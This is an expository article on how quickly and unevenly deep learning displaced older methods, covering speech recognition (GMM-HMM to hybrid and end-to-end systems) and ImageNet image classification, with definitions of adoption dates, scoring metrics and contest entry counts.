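# How fast and how unevenly deep learning displaced older methods across machine learning subfields

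## The older methods and how to date a switch

In machine learning, a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, was a minority interest in most of the field in 2010. By 2026 it had replaced the older methods in most subfields, but at very uneven speeds. Speech recognition and image classification switched in two or three years, while prediction from ordinary tables of data switched late and only in part. To compare those speeds, we need to know what the older methods were and agree on when a subfield counts as having switched, which is harder than it looks.

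### Models, features and networks

A learned model is a formula f(x; θ), where x is the input, θ stands for the adjustable numbers, called parameters, and the value of f is the prediction. Training means searching for the θ that makes the average error small over examples with known answers. The model can only be as good as those examples. In *Deep Learning in Science*, Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2020) describe a program trained only on white swans, which may well predict that all swans are white. Researchers therefore judge a model on test data not used in training. A benchmark is a fixed dataset of this kind, with a score used to compare methods.

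For most of the field's history, the model's input x consisted of measurements that people had designed to describe a photograph or recording, known as hand-built features. Bianchini and colleagues explain the difficulty of working from raw pixels using the example of a face recognizer that looks for a nose. Nobody can say exactly what a nose is in pixels, because its appearance changes with shape, shadow and viewing angle. Vision researchers therefore wrote programs that measured more stable features, such as the directions of edges in small patches. Speech researchers did the same for sound. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, describe a highly engineered preprocessing step that discards whatever specialists considered irrelevant in the waveform. One strong system of the time represented each short slice of audio with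 39 numbers.

A neural network consists of many copies of one simple unit. Unit j adds up the outputs y of the units below it, each multiplied by a weight w, plus a constant b, and squashes the total:

x_j = b_j + Σ_i y_i w_ij, and y_j = 1 / (1 + e^(−x_j))

The weights and constants are called parameters. Units are arranged in layers, and the last layer turns its totals into probabilities over the possible answers. Training works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error (back-propagation), then adjusts every weight slightly to make the error smaller. The lower layers do the job of the older methods' hand-built features, and training sets their weights along with all the others. Results on TIMIT, a small speech dataset, are direct evidence that the lower layers can do this job. The best networks that Hinton and colleagues report had an error rate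 1.7 percentage points lower when given a cruder description of the sound than when given the refined one that the older models needed.

A subfield's incumbent method is the one most groups used before the switch. Each gets one line here and an explanation in the section on its subfield.

| Subfield | Incumbent method |
|---|---|
| Speech recognition | GMM-HMM: Gaussian mixture models score the sounds, and a hidden Markov model orders them in time |
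| Image classification | Hand-built edge features, pooled into one long vector per image, with a simple linear classifier on top |
| Object detection | Templates of edge features that slide across the image |
| Machine translation | Phrase-based translation, which assembles output from phrase pairs counted in translated text |
| Search | Word-matching formulas, often with a learned ranker over hand-built features |
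| Recommendation | Matrix factorization, which gives each user and each item a short list of numbers and multiplies them |
| Time-series forecasting | Statistical formulas such as exponential smoothing, fitted to each series separately |
| Tabular prediction | Gradient-boosted trees: many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it |

Some of the older methods also spread slowly when they were new. According to Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, two laboratories independently applied hidden Markov models to speech around 1972, but the combination with Gaussian mixtures became dominant only by the 1990s. They give part of the credit to the roughly yearly contests run by the US defence research agency, where laboratories could see which ideas had cut errors the year before and borrow them. Contests of this kind, now usually called shared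 tasks, supply much of the evidence for dating a switch. They probably also speed it up, so a subfield with a famous contest may have moved fast partly because of the contest.

### The scores

Four scores recur. Word error rate, for speech, compares the recognizer's text with a human transcript and counts the words it inserted, substituted and deleted:

word error rate = 100 × (insertions + substitutions + deletions) / words in the correct transcript

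Jurafsky and Martin calculate the word error rate for a garbled transcript of a 13-word telephone sentence. The transcript has three insertions, six substitutions and one deletion, so the rate is 10/13, or 76.9%. Because insertions count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%. It also depends heavily on the material. Around 2023–24, good systems had error rates of about 1.4% on clean audiobooks and 25.5% on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. Papers often quote relative reductions. Hinton and colleagues report a fall from 27.4% to 18.5% on recorded telephone conversations, which is a reduction of 8.9 percentage points, or about a third of the errors.

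Top-5 error is used in image classification, specifically in ImageNet, a yearly contest with 1,000 object categories. It is the share of images for which none of a program's five guesses matches the label. ImageNet (2012) allowed up to five guesses per image because a photograph of a dog on a sofa may be labeled only "sofa", and a program that answers "dog" has made no real mistake. Five random guesses would give an error of 99.5%.

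Detection is harder to score, because the program must draw a box around every object and say what it is. A box normally counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account of the contest, gives the details. Scorers sort all the boxes for one category by the program's confidence and go down the list. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects found so far. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. If the test images hold two bicycles and the program's three boxes are right, wrong and right in that order, precision is 1/1 when it finds the first bicycle and 2/3 when it finds the second, so average precision is 0.83. Mean average precision is the mean of average precision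 over all categories.

Translation has no single right answer, and its usual score, BLEU, is the crudest of the four. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced it in *Bleu* (2002). BLEU measures what share of the runs of one, two, three and four words in the output also occur in a human translation. It takes the geometric mean of those four shares and multiplies it by a penalty if the output is too short. If the output is "the cat sat on a mat" and the human wrote "the cat sat on the mat", the shares are 5/6, 3/5, 2/4 and 1/3. Their geometric mean is 0.537 and the lengths agree, so the score is 53.7 out of 100. One wrong word therefore lowers the score by 46 points. Researchers pool the counts over a whole test set before computing the score, because such accidents even out.

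BLEU scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored the output of a single translation system under several common ways of splitting text into words, and the scores differed by about one point on average and by as much as 1.8. Adding a second human translation to match against raised an English–Finnish score from 22.04 to 25.25. Post also tried to find out which settings well-known papers had used, including several landmark neural ones, and often could not. A one-point lead for a neural system over a phrase-based one is therefore weak evidence when the two scores come from different papers. The yearly translation contest avoids the problem because its organisers score every entry in the same way.

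### Four dates and a lag

"When did the field switch?" has at least four reasonable answers.

1. The first competitive result is the point at which a neural system comes level, or nearly level, with the best existing score. A published score fixes it.
2. The first clear win comes when a neural system beats a well-tuned incumbent on the subfield's own benchmark, by more than settings or chance could explain. The best evidence is a shared-task ranking.
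3. The majority date is the year in which more than half of the contest entries, or of the papers, use neural networks. Somebody has to count them.
4. Production use starts when a company runs the method in a product. Usually the only evidence is the company's announcement.

The adoption lag is the time between two of these dates, normally from the first clear win to the majority.

Speech shows why the first two need separating. Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury (2013) recall in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* that the 2009 network on TIMIT was only slightly better than the best single system then in the literature. That result was competitive, but TIMIT is a small dataset, and Hinton and colleagues warn that gains on it do not necessarily carry over to large vocabularies. The drop from 27.4% to 18.5% on a large public benchmark is a clear win.

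Counts and announcements are weaker evidence. Contest entries come from the most eager teams and papers come from everybody, so deep learning will tend to reach a majority of contest entries before it reaches a majority of papers. A later section covers how to count papers by subject. Companies choose when to announce a switch, and an announcement may cover only one product in one language. Retrospective accounts can be even vaguer. Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* describes how a student of the neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton brought the new speech method to Google, which "quickly" put it on Android phones, but it gives no date.

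How much the choice of dates matters is easiest to see in an invented case. Imagine a yearly contest in reading handwritten receipts.

| Year | Best older system, error | Best neural system, error | Entries that use a network | Entries that are neural throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 20.5% | 21.0% | 1 of 20 | 0 |
| 2013 | 19.0% | 14.0% | 2 of 20 | 0 |
| 2014 | 18.6% | 12.5% | 7 of 22 | 1 |
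| 2015 | 18.4% | 11.3% | 15 of 24 | 4 |
| 2017 | 18.2% | 8.9% | 24 of 24 | 10 |
| 2018 | no entry | 7.6% | 25 of 25 | 16 |

In 2019 a bank announces that a neural system now reads its customers' receipts. The switch in receipt reading looks fast if measured from the clear win in 2013 to the majority in 2015, which is two years, but slow if measured from the competitive result in 2009 to production in 2019, which is ten. The two-year figure is also uncertain. Because the contest meets once a year, the win could have come at any time between the 2012 and 2013 meetings, and the majority at any time between the 2014 and 2015 meetings, so the true lag is between one and three years. The same uncertainty affects later sections that fit S-shaped (logistic) curves to such counts.

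### Why first use is a poor starting date

The first use of a neural network on a problem is a poor date for the switch, since for speech and vision it would put the start in the 1950s. Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron, built in the late 1950s to recognize images, connected a 400-pixel camera to 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed how little a network with a single layer of weights could recognize, and interest faded. It returned after 1986, when David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how back-propagation could train networks with hidden layers. Bell Labs used such networks to read handwritten digits, and by 1996 commercial machines used the technology to read bank cheques. But neural networks stayed marginal until the 2010s, according to Communications of the ACM. Bianchini and colleagues follow the standard division of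 neural network research into three waves, the last beginning around 2006.

Speech recognition went through the same cycle. *Speech Recognition by Machine, A Review* (2010) dates the first use of neural networks to the 1950s and their return to the late 1980s. By the 1990s, according to *Adaptation Algorithms for Neural Network-Based Speech Recognition* (2020), recognizers that used neural networks came close to the state of the art. Hinton and colleagues attribute the stall that followed to hardware and training methods that could not handle many layers and large amounts of data. Networks with a single hidden layer brought too small a gain to challenge the established methods. In *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, Dean (2022) recalls believing, in a 1990 undergraduate thesis, that 64 processors instead of one would be enough. Dean estimates that about a million times more computing power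 was needed, which became available only around 2008.

Speech and vision both took more than half a century to switch when measured from first use, but that figure doesn't show how fast people changed methods once the new one worked. The cheque readers used neural networks in production sixteen years before the 2012 ImageNet contest, so the four dates may be out of order unless they all refer to the same task.

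The near miss of the 1990s is harder to handle, because "close to the state of the art" is roughly what a competitive result means. The workable rule is to take the competitive result that began the run of work leading to the win, which for speech is the one from 2009. This rule depends on hindsight, since a researcher in 1992 who saw a network nearly match the incumbent could not have known that the win was almost twenty years away. Anyone using these dates for prediction has to account for such false starts.

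### Networks inside old systems

The network that won in speech around 2012 replaced only one part of the recognizer. In the GMM-HMM system, Gaussian mixtures score how well a slice of sound fits each state of the hidden Markov model, and the Markov model strings the states together into words. The newer hybrid DNN-HMM uses a deep network for the scoring. The network outputs the probability of each state given the sound, and dividing by how common the state is gives the quantity the Markov model uses, up to a factor that makes no difference. Deng and colleagues count it as an advantage that the decoding procedure stays largely unchanged. Hinton and colleagues also used the old system for training. They labeled every slice of audio with a state using a finished GMM-HMM recognizer, then trained the network to predict those labels.

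Such a change is a partial switch. In a full switch, one network goes from input to output, as in neural machine translation, where it reads the source sentence and writes the target sentence. In the 1990s and 2000s, some speech groups made a smaller change than the hybrid, using a small network only to compute extra features for the Gaussian mixtures. *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2014) dates neural acoustic models back more than twenty years but says they became a standard component of the best systems only much more recently. Counting every system that contained a network would put the switch earlier.

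Partial and full switches therefore need separate counts and separate majority dates. In the invented receipt contest, entries that use a network pass half in 2015, and fully neural entries do so only in 2018, so the adoption lag is two years by the first count and five by the second. Real contests show the same gap. In 2013 the vast majority of ImageNet classification entries used convolutional networks, a type of neural network designed for images, while the winner of the contest's detection task that year had added a network to an older pipeline.

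## Speech recognition

Speech recognition moved to deep learning in two stages. Between 2009 and about 2014, deep networks replaced Gaussian mixtures for scoring sounds, while recognizers kept the hidden Markov model. From 2015, researchers began to replace the hidden Markov model too, but this went more slowly. Much of the difference in speed comes from how older recognizers were divided into parts.

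### How the GMM-HMM recognizer works

The recognizer first cuts a recording into overlapping frames. A frame usually lasts 25 milliseconds and a new one starts every 10 milliseconds, so one second of speech yields about 100 frames. For each frame, the recognizer computes 13 numbers describing its energy and the rough shape of its spectrum. It then adds each number's rate of change and how fast that rate is changing, for a total of 39 numbers per frame.

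Next, the recognizer scores the sounds. A pronunciation dictionary spells each word as a string of phones, the distinct sounds of a language, and the hidden Markov model splits each phone into three states, roughly its beginning, middle and end. A phone's sound depends on its neighbours, so large systems keep a separate version for each combination of left and right neighbour. Most combinations are rare, so these systems pool similar states. The Switchboard recognizer that Hinton and colleagues describe had 9,304 of these context-dependent states, with 40 Gaussian curves for each. For every state q, the curves give p(x_t | q), how probable the frame's numbers x_t would be if the speaker were in that state.

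The last step is the search for words. The recognizer looks for the word sequence w that maximizes p(x | w) · p(w). The second factor is the language model, which estimates how likely the words are from counts of short word runs in text. The first factor comes from the best path through the states:

p(x | w) ≈ max over paths q of π(q_0) · Π_{t≥1} a(q_{t−1}, q_t) · Π_{t≥0} p(x_t | q_t)

Here π(q_0) is the probability of starting in a state and a(q_{t−1}, q_t) is the probability of moving from one state to the next. The number of paths grows exponentially with the length of the recording, but the program needs to keep only the best path into each state at each frame. This shortcut assumes that each state depends only on the one before it and that each frame depends only on its own state. In *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition*, Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton call both assumptions unrealistic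 and explain that the assumptions keep the search manageable.

### What the hybrid changed

The hybrid DNN-HMM changes one factor in that formula, p(x_t | q_t). The network's output is p(q_t | x_t), and Bayes' rule shows why the recognizer divides it by how common the state is:

p(x_t | q_t) = p(q_t | x_t) · p(x_t) / p(q_t)

The term p(x_t) is the same for every candidate word sequence, so it can be left out of the search. The prior p(q_t) is the share of training frames labeled with that state.

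Suppose silence makes up 30% of the training frames and the first state of "s" makes up 1%. For a frame at the end of a pause, the network gives silence a probability of 0.45 and "s" a probability of 0.30. Dividing by the priors gives 0.45/0.30 = 1.5 for silence and 0.30/0.01 = 30 for "s". If the hidden Markov model gives a 0.9 probability of staying in silence and 0.1 of moving to "s", silence scores 1.35 and "s" scores 3.0. Without the division, they would score 0.405 and 0.030, and the recognizer would miss the consonant. Dahl, Yu and colleagues (2011), in *Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition with Context-Dependent DBN-HMMs*, found the division very important for recordings with long silences, although it makes little difference on some other tasks.

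The network also uses more sound at once. Dahl and colleagues gave it 11 neighbouring frames, or 429 numbers covering about an eighth of a second. Gaussian mixtures gain little from this, because speech groups used simplified Gaussians that need nearly uncorrelated inputs, and neighbouring frames are very similar. Ravanelli (2017), in *Deep Learning for Distant Speech Recognition*, lists the ability to use long stretches of sound as a main reason for deep learning's success in speech.

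### Why the networks of the 1990s fell short

The near-miss hybrids of the 1990s used the formula above well before 2011. *Application of Pretrained Deep Neural Networks to Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Jaitly, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) lists what let the Gaussian systems pull ahead. Gaussian systems took less computation to train, and the work divided easily among many machines, so groups could train big models on big datasets. Researchers also learned to adapt them to individual speakers and to train them directly to reduce errors. The single-layer networks, meanwhile, mostly predicted context-independent states, which ignore the neighbouring phones.

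Dahl and colleagues trained networks of several depths with both kinds of state, so they in effect reran the 1990s design on modern data. The scores are the percentage of voice-search queries in the development data that each system got entirely right after training on 24 hours of speech.

| System | Queries fully correct |
|---|---|
| Best GMM-HMM | 65.5% |
| Network, 1 hidden layer, context-independent states | 59.3% |
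| Network, 3 hidden layers, context-independent states | 64.2% |
| Network, 1 hidden layer, context-dependent states | 68.1% |
| Network, 5 hidden layers, context-dependent states | 70.3% |

The design closest to the 1990s hybrids clearly loses, but changing only its states to context-dependent ones puts it ahead. On this task, the choice of states therefore mattered more than depth. Depth played a bigger role in the Switchboard results of Hinton and colleagues, where a network with one hidden layer had a word error rate of 29.4%, compared with 27.4% for the Gaussian system. Adding neighbouring frames lowered the network's error rate to 25.7%, and spreading the same number of weights over seven layers lowered it to 19.6%.

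Researchers tried context-dependent networks in the 1990s but lacked the computing power to use them at full scale. Dahl and colleagues took about four days to train their best voice-search network on one graphics processor, which they found about 30 times faster than an ordinary processor alone. On the ordinary processor, training would have taken about four months, even though that processor was far faster than anything available in 1992.

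### The experiments of 2009 to 2012

The revival of neural networks in speech recognition began with phone recognition on TIMIT, a task in which the system outputs phones, so no word-level language model can mask its errors. In 2009, Mohamed and colleagues trained a network on 462 speakers and tested it on 24 others. The network had 183 outputs, three states for each of 61 phones, and reached a phone error rate of 23.0%, against 24.4% for the best earlier result. A year later, *Phone Recognition with the Mean-Covariance Restricted Boltzmann Machine*, by Dahl et al., reported 20.5%. Another group lowered the GMM-HMM error rate to 21.7% by using techniques from large-vocabulary systems, which left neural networks with a lead of 1.2 points. Researchers at Microsoft found that the 2009 network made very different errors from the best older system, which, according to Deng and colleagues, gave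 them a reason to continue.

These networks were first pre-trained one layer at a time without labels. The first layer learned to model the sound, and each later layer learned to model the output of the one below. Back-propagation then adjusted all the layers together using the labels. Pre-training revived researchers' interest in deep networks but proved mostly unnecessary. On Switchboard it improved results by less than one percentage point, and Deng and colleagues report that random starting weights of a sensible size work as well when labeled data are plentiful. In 2012, Hinton and colleagues credited most of the gain to neighbouring frames and context-dependent states.

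Deep learning first succeeded at large-vocabulary speech recognition in the summer of 2010, when George Dahl, a Toronto student, was an intern at Microsoft. The team tested it on Bing mobile voice search, where people asked aloud for businesses and places, often over noise or music. Queries averaged 2.1 words, so the team scored whole queries rather than individual words. On 12,758 test queries, the best network got 69.6% right and the best Gaussian system got 63.8%, so the network made 16% fewer errors.

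Dahl and colleagues also cite a Gaussian system that reached only 62.9% accuracy after training on 2,100 hours of the same kind of speech, nearly 90 times as much as the network used. The comparison somewhat overstates the network's advantage, because most of those hours had automatic transcripts that were about 90% accurate and the Gaussian system used a weaker training method. Other laboratories could not check the result because the dataset was private.

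*Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) applied the method already used for voice search, unaltered, to Switchboard, a public collection of recorded telephone conversations. With seven hidden layers and 309 hours of training speech, the network cut the word error rate from 27.4% to 18.5%. A Gaussian system needed 2,000 hours of training speech, adaptation to each speaker and several passes over every recording to reach 18.6%.

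That clear win, however, was over a standard research system, not the most elaborate one built. Saon, Kuo and colleagues (2015), in *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*, recall that IBM's Gaussian entry won a US government evaluation in 2004 with a word error rate of 15.2%. The 2011 network reached 16.1% on a different Switchboard test set, so the two numbers are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that the first hybrid matched the results of years of careful engineering more than it surpassed them. The hybrid was much simpler, and by 2015 several laboratories were getting 12% to 14% with hybrids.

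In 2012, researchers from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM published a joint paper on deep learning in speech recognition. The error rates shown here are its results on five tasks. The voice search figure is the share of queries with at least one mistake, and the others are word error rates.

| Task | Training speech for the network | GMM-HMM | Hybrid DNN-HMM | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
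| Switchboard | 309 hours | 27.4% | 18.5% | 32% |
| Google voice input | 5,870 hours | 16.0% | 12.3% | 23% |
| Bing voice search | 24 hours | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
| YouTube | 1,400 hours | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |
| English broadcast news | 50 hours | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |

The network had a lower error rate than the older system every time, but the margins varied widely. Its 23% reduction in errors against Google's baseline is more impressive because that baseline was trained on far more speech. The gain was smallest on broadcast news, against IBM's highly tuned Gaussian system. IBM also reached a 17.5% error rate there by keeping the Gaussian mixtures and feeding them features computed by a deep network. Groups that wanted to keep Gaussian mixtures could therefore have done so for a while without losing accuracy, at least on that task.

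### Into products

On 14 June 2012, about ten months after the Switchboard paper, Microsoft announced in Rob Knies's *Deep-Neural-Network Speech Recognition Debuts* that it was putting the paper's method into its Audio Video Indexing Service. Microsoft called this the first commercial product to use deep-network speech recognition.

Google followed within two months. *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning* (Vanhoucke, 2012), a post dated 6 August, linked the new technology to Jelly Bean, that summer's Android release. The account in Communications of the ACM does not include the August date. According to VentureBeat, Vanhoucke put the improvement at 20% to 25%, which is consistent with the 23% that Jaitly and colleagues measured.

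Other products took longer, even at the same companies. Microsoft brought deep networks to voice search on US Windows phones in June 2013, three years after the experiment on Bing queries. The Bing team reported results twice as fast and 15 percent more accurate. Google Voice, which turns voicemail into text, had used Gaussian mixtures since its launch in 2009. It changed only in 2015 to a recurrent network, which carries information forward from frame to frame (Beaufays, 2015, *The neural networks behind Google Voice transcription*). Google's two production dates are therefore three years apart. IBM's adoption is harder to date, because the 2015 system of Saon and colleagues was a research system and its date doesn't show when customers got one.

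In the first switch, deep networks achieved a competitive result in 2009 and a clear win in 2011, entered production in 2012, and reached a majority by 2014 at the latest. The majority date is the weakest because it rests on specialists' judgment of the leading systems, not a count of papers. *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* describes deep networks as central to nearly all state-of-the-art recognizers by 2014. Taken at face value, this puts the adoption lag at three years or less.

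### Replacing the hidden Markov model

The hybrid still needed a pronunciation dictionary, a separate language model and a finished GMM-HMM recognizer to label its training frames. An end-to-end system replaces these with one network, trained on a single objective, that turns sound into characters, pieces of words or whole words. The obstacle is that a second of speech has 100 frames and perhaps 15 characters, and the transcript doesn't show which frames belong to which character.

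Connectionist temporal classification, or CTC, gets around this by adding a blank symbol to the alphabet and summing over every possible alignment. A small invented case shows the arithmetic. Take three frames and the transcript "AT". At each frame the network gives a probability to A, T and blank:

| | A | T | blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Frame 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Frame 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

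Merging repeated letters and then deleting blanks turns five sequences into "AT": A-A-T (probability 0.126), A-T-T (0.126), A-T-blank (0.036), A-blank-T (0.168) and blank-A-T (0.063). The transcript's probability is their sum, 0.519. Training raises this sum without anyone having to decide in advance where the A ends.

CTC treats the frames as independent, so it does not learn which letters tend to follow which. *Adaptation Algorithms for Neural Network-Based Speech Recognition* describes two designs that learn these patterns. The RNN transducer adds a second network that takes the symbols produced so far as input. An attention-based encoder-decoder can also draw on any part of the recording as it produces each symbol, but it normally needs the whole utterance before it can start.

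The second switch began when some specialists still expected hidden Markov models to keep their place. *Fast and Accurate Recurrent Neural Network Acoustic Models for Speech Recognition* (2015) reports that networks first trained with CTC to output phones had equalled context-dependent hidden Markov models. This covered only part of the job, since a system that outputs phones still needs a dictionary to get words. The clear win came around 2018, when a Google team led by Chung-Cheng Chiu brought an attention-based model to a 5.6% word error rate on voice search, against 6.7% for the company's best conventional system. In March 2019 Google added an RNN transducer that ran entirely on the phone to the keyboard of its Pixel phones, at first for American English only.

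Researchers still widely used hybrid systems in 2020, when *Adaptation Algorithms* covered both hybrid and end-to-end systems. By late 2025, the systems with the lowest average error rates on the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of speech recognizers, passed a speech network's output to a large language model that wrote the transcript. CTC and transducer systems were a little less accurate and much faster.

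End-to-end networks faced a stronger incumbent than the first neural systems had, because the incumbent was already neural and used a separate language model that was hard for an end-to-end network to match. Saon and colleagues reached a word error rate of 8.0% on Switchboard in 2015, and the last 1.3 points of improvement came almost entirely from better language models, with the acoustic networks unchanged. A separate language model learns from ordinary text, which is cheap, whereas an end-to-end network learns mainly from transcribed speech, which is expensive, although developers can train part of an RNN transducer on text beforehand.

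### Why the first switch was quick

The first switch was probably fast because groups could keep nearly everything they had. Dahl and colleagues made only minimal modifications to their existing recognizer, keeping its dictionary, language model, search and recorded speech. The old system also supplied the training labels, so its quality affected the new system's accuracy. When Dahl and colleagues took their labels from a better Gaussian recognizer, the network's accuracy on development data rose from 70.3% to 70.7%, and relabeling the speech with the network itself raised it to 71.7%. A laboratory with a strong existing recognizer therefore had a head start. In 2015, Saon and colleagues still listed a strong GMM-HMM among the reasons for their success.

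The new recognizer could also run faster than real time. A deep network uses nearly all of its weights on every frame, and a plain implementation took 1.6 seconds to process one second of speech. Storing the weights at lower precision and using special processor instructions cut that to 0.21 seconds with no loss of accuracy.

The main obstacle was training time, which Navdeep Jaitly and colleagues called a significant hurdle to wide adoption. At Google, one pass through the voice-search data took about 321 hours, or 13 days. This delayed adoption very little. Google had the method on phones that same year, and by 2013 it had software that spread the training over a large cluster. Companies with enough money could overcome the obstacle, and they also had the researchers, since both Dahl and Jaitly did their experiments at the companies while at the University of Toronto.

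Compatibility can't be the whole explanation. The hybrids of the 1990s fitted into the old recognizer just as well, but they didn't replace the Gaussian mixtures. By 2011 the gain had grown to a third fewer errors on a benchmark that every laboratory knew. The slower second switch, to end-to-end systems, is consistent with both explanations, because those systems reused less of the old recognizer and also reduced errors by less, about a sixth in Google's 2018 results.

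## Image recognition and object detection

Image classification switched to deep learning faster than speech recognition did. Speech groups replaced only one part of their recognizers, whereas the winner of the 2012 ImageNet contest replaced every step between the pixels and the answer with a neural network. A year later, 16 of the 18 teams in the classification task used the same kind of network. Object detection switched about a year after classification. In optical flow, which measures how each pixel moves between two video frames, networks overtook older methods only between 2018 and 2020. By 2025, they had only partly replaced the older way of building 3D models from photographs.

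### The hand-built pipeline

Around 2010, a good image classifier worked in three steps. The first described small patches of the image. SIFT, the best-known descriptor, divides a patch of 16 × 16 pixels into 16 cells and records how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions in each cell. The resulting 128 numbers barely change if the patch gets brighter or shifts by a pixel. HOG, the usual descriptor for object detection, records similar measurements on a regular grid. In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2014) compare both to cells in the first visual area of the primate brain and note that recognition happens several stages later.

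The second step, pooling, turned thousands of patches into one vector of fixed length. The strongest groups in 2012 used Fisher vectors, which rely on Gaussian mixtures, as speech recognizers did. A program fits K Gaussian curves to patches from many images. For each curve, it then records how far a new image's patches lie from the curve's centre on average and how their spread differs from the curve's. With D numbers per patch, the vector has 2KD entries. According to the Oxford team's description on ImageNet's 2012 results page, the team used 1,024 curves and got vectors of about 135,000 numbers, which works out to about 66 numbers per patch. The team made one such vector for edges and another for colour, then joined them.

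The last step was a linear classifier for each category, which multiplied each entry of the vector by a weight and added up the results. The program's five guesses were the categories with the highest totals. With 270,000 entries and 1,000 categories, the classifiers had about 270 million weights, more than four times as many as the network that beat the program. These weights formed a single layer and were the only part of the program learned from the labels, so the labels could not change the features.

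### What the convolutional network replaced

That network, now known as AlexNet, had 60 million parameters. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, describes its five convolutional layers and three ordinary ones. A unit in a convolutional layer looks at a small window of the layer below, and the layer applies the same weights at every position. Leaving out the colour channels, the output at position (i, j) is

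y(i, j) = max(0, b + Σ_{p,q} w(p, q) · x(i + p, j + q))

Weight sharing greatly reduces the number of parameters. Each of the 96 filters in AlexNet's first layer covers 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, which takes 363 weights and a bias, so the layer has 34,944 parameters. A single unit connected to every pixel of the 224 × 224 colour image would need 150,528 weights.

After training, the first-layer filters respond to edges at various angles and to contrasts of colour, much like hand-designed descriptors. The network's advantage came from the higher layers, which it also learned from the labels. When Krizhevsky and his co-authors removed any one convolutional layer, the results got worse, although each held no more than 1% of the parameters.

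Convolutional networks were common in the 1990s, but Girshick and colleagues recall that they then fell out of fashion as another classifier, the support vector machine, rose. The main changes by 2012 were in data and hardware. Earlier labeled image collections had tens of thousands of pictures, while the contest supplied 1.2 million. Even that was too few for 60 million parameters, so the Toronto team enlarged the data by a factor of 2,048 by cropping each image at 32 × 32 offsets and mirroring the crops, though the resulting copies are very similar to one another. It also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in two of the layers at each training step so that no unit can rely on particular others. The max(0, ·) in the formula replaced the squashing function of older networks and made training several times faster. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards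 with 3 gigabytes of memory each.

### The 2012 contest

The classification task had 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. Trained on those images alone, AlexNet had a top-5 error of 16.4%. A second AlexNet entry, which also used images from the wider ImageNet collection, got 15.3%. The runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, got 26.2% with Fisher vectors. The like-for-like comparison is 16.4% against 26.2%, or 37% fewer errors, though accounts of the contest usually compare 15.3% with 26.2%.

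The gap between AlexNet and Tokyo was too large to be due to chance. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* gives 99.9% confidence intervals of 16.0–16.8% for AlexNet's error and 25.7–26.7% for Tokyo's. The older methods had similar error rates. The second, third and fourth teams were within one percentage point of each other, and the winning errors of the two previous years were 28.2% and 25.8%, on slightly different sets of categories. AlexNet also won the task of locating the main object in each picture, with an error of 34.2% against 50.0% for Oxford.

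On ImageNet, deep learning's first competitive result was also its first clear win, whereas in speech recognition the two came two years apart. Neural networks already had excellent scores on small tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits, but few vision researchers expected those results to carry over to photographs. In a later prologue to the AlexNet paper, Krizhevsky and his co-authors recall that a leading vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and so offered no insight into how to design a vision system.

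### Counting the entries

The team counts below cover the classification task and come from the descriptions ImageNet published for nearly every entry. The fourth column excludes teams whose best run also used hand-built features. The errors are for entries trained only on the supplied images.

| Year | Teams | Teams using a convolutional network | Of these, no hand-built features in best run | Best network error | Best error without a network |
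|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 16.4% | 26.2% |
| 2013 | 18 | 16 | 13 | 11.7% | 22.4% |
| 2014 | 25 | 24 | 22 | 6.7% | 99.5% |

By either count, neural networks first became the majority in 2013, one contest after their clear win. The 99.5% error in the last row is the rate expected from random guessing. It came from a University of Isfahan team, the only one in 2014 that still classified SIFT features without a network, and something had presumably gone wrong with its submission. The older methods were still improving when teams stopped entering them. In 2013, the National University of Singapore's traditional system, which the team also combined with networks, had a 22.4% error on its own, better than every non-neural result of 2012.

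Fourteen of the 16 teams that used networks in 2013 had not entered the classification task the year before. Of the five teams that had used older methods in 2012, Amsterdam changed to networks and Oxford combined a network with a deeper version of its Fisher vectors. Tokyo kept its Fisher vectors, reached 24.4%, and added a network only in 2014. The two teams with members from Xerox did not return. The contest drew 24 teams across all its tasks in 2013, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined, so the number of network teams reflects new entrants as much as teams changing methods. Contest entries do not show what the older groups published afterwards.

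Entering the ImageNet competition with a deep network took little hardware. The Toronto team had released its graphics-card code, and a group at Berkeley entered an open-source copy of AlexNet in 2013, mainly to advertise it, and got an error of 19.2%. According to ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013*, a team from a research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security trained a smaller network on one graphics card in two days. Its error was 26.2%, the same as the 2012 runner-up's. Matthew Zeiler, who won the 2013 task as the sole member of the team Clarifai, trained each large network for ten days on one card. Speech laboratories with thousands of hours of recordings needed much more computing.

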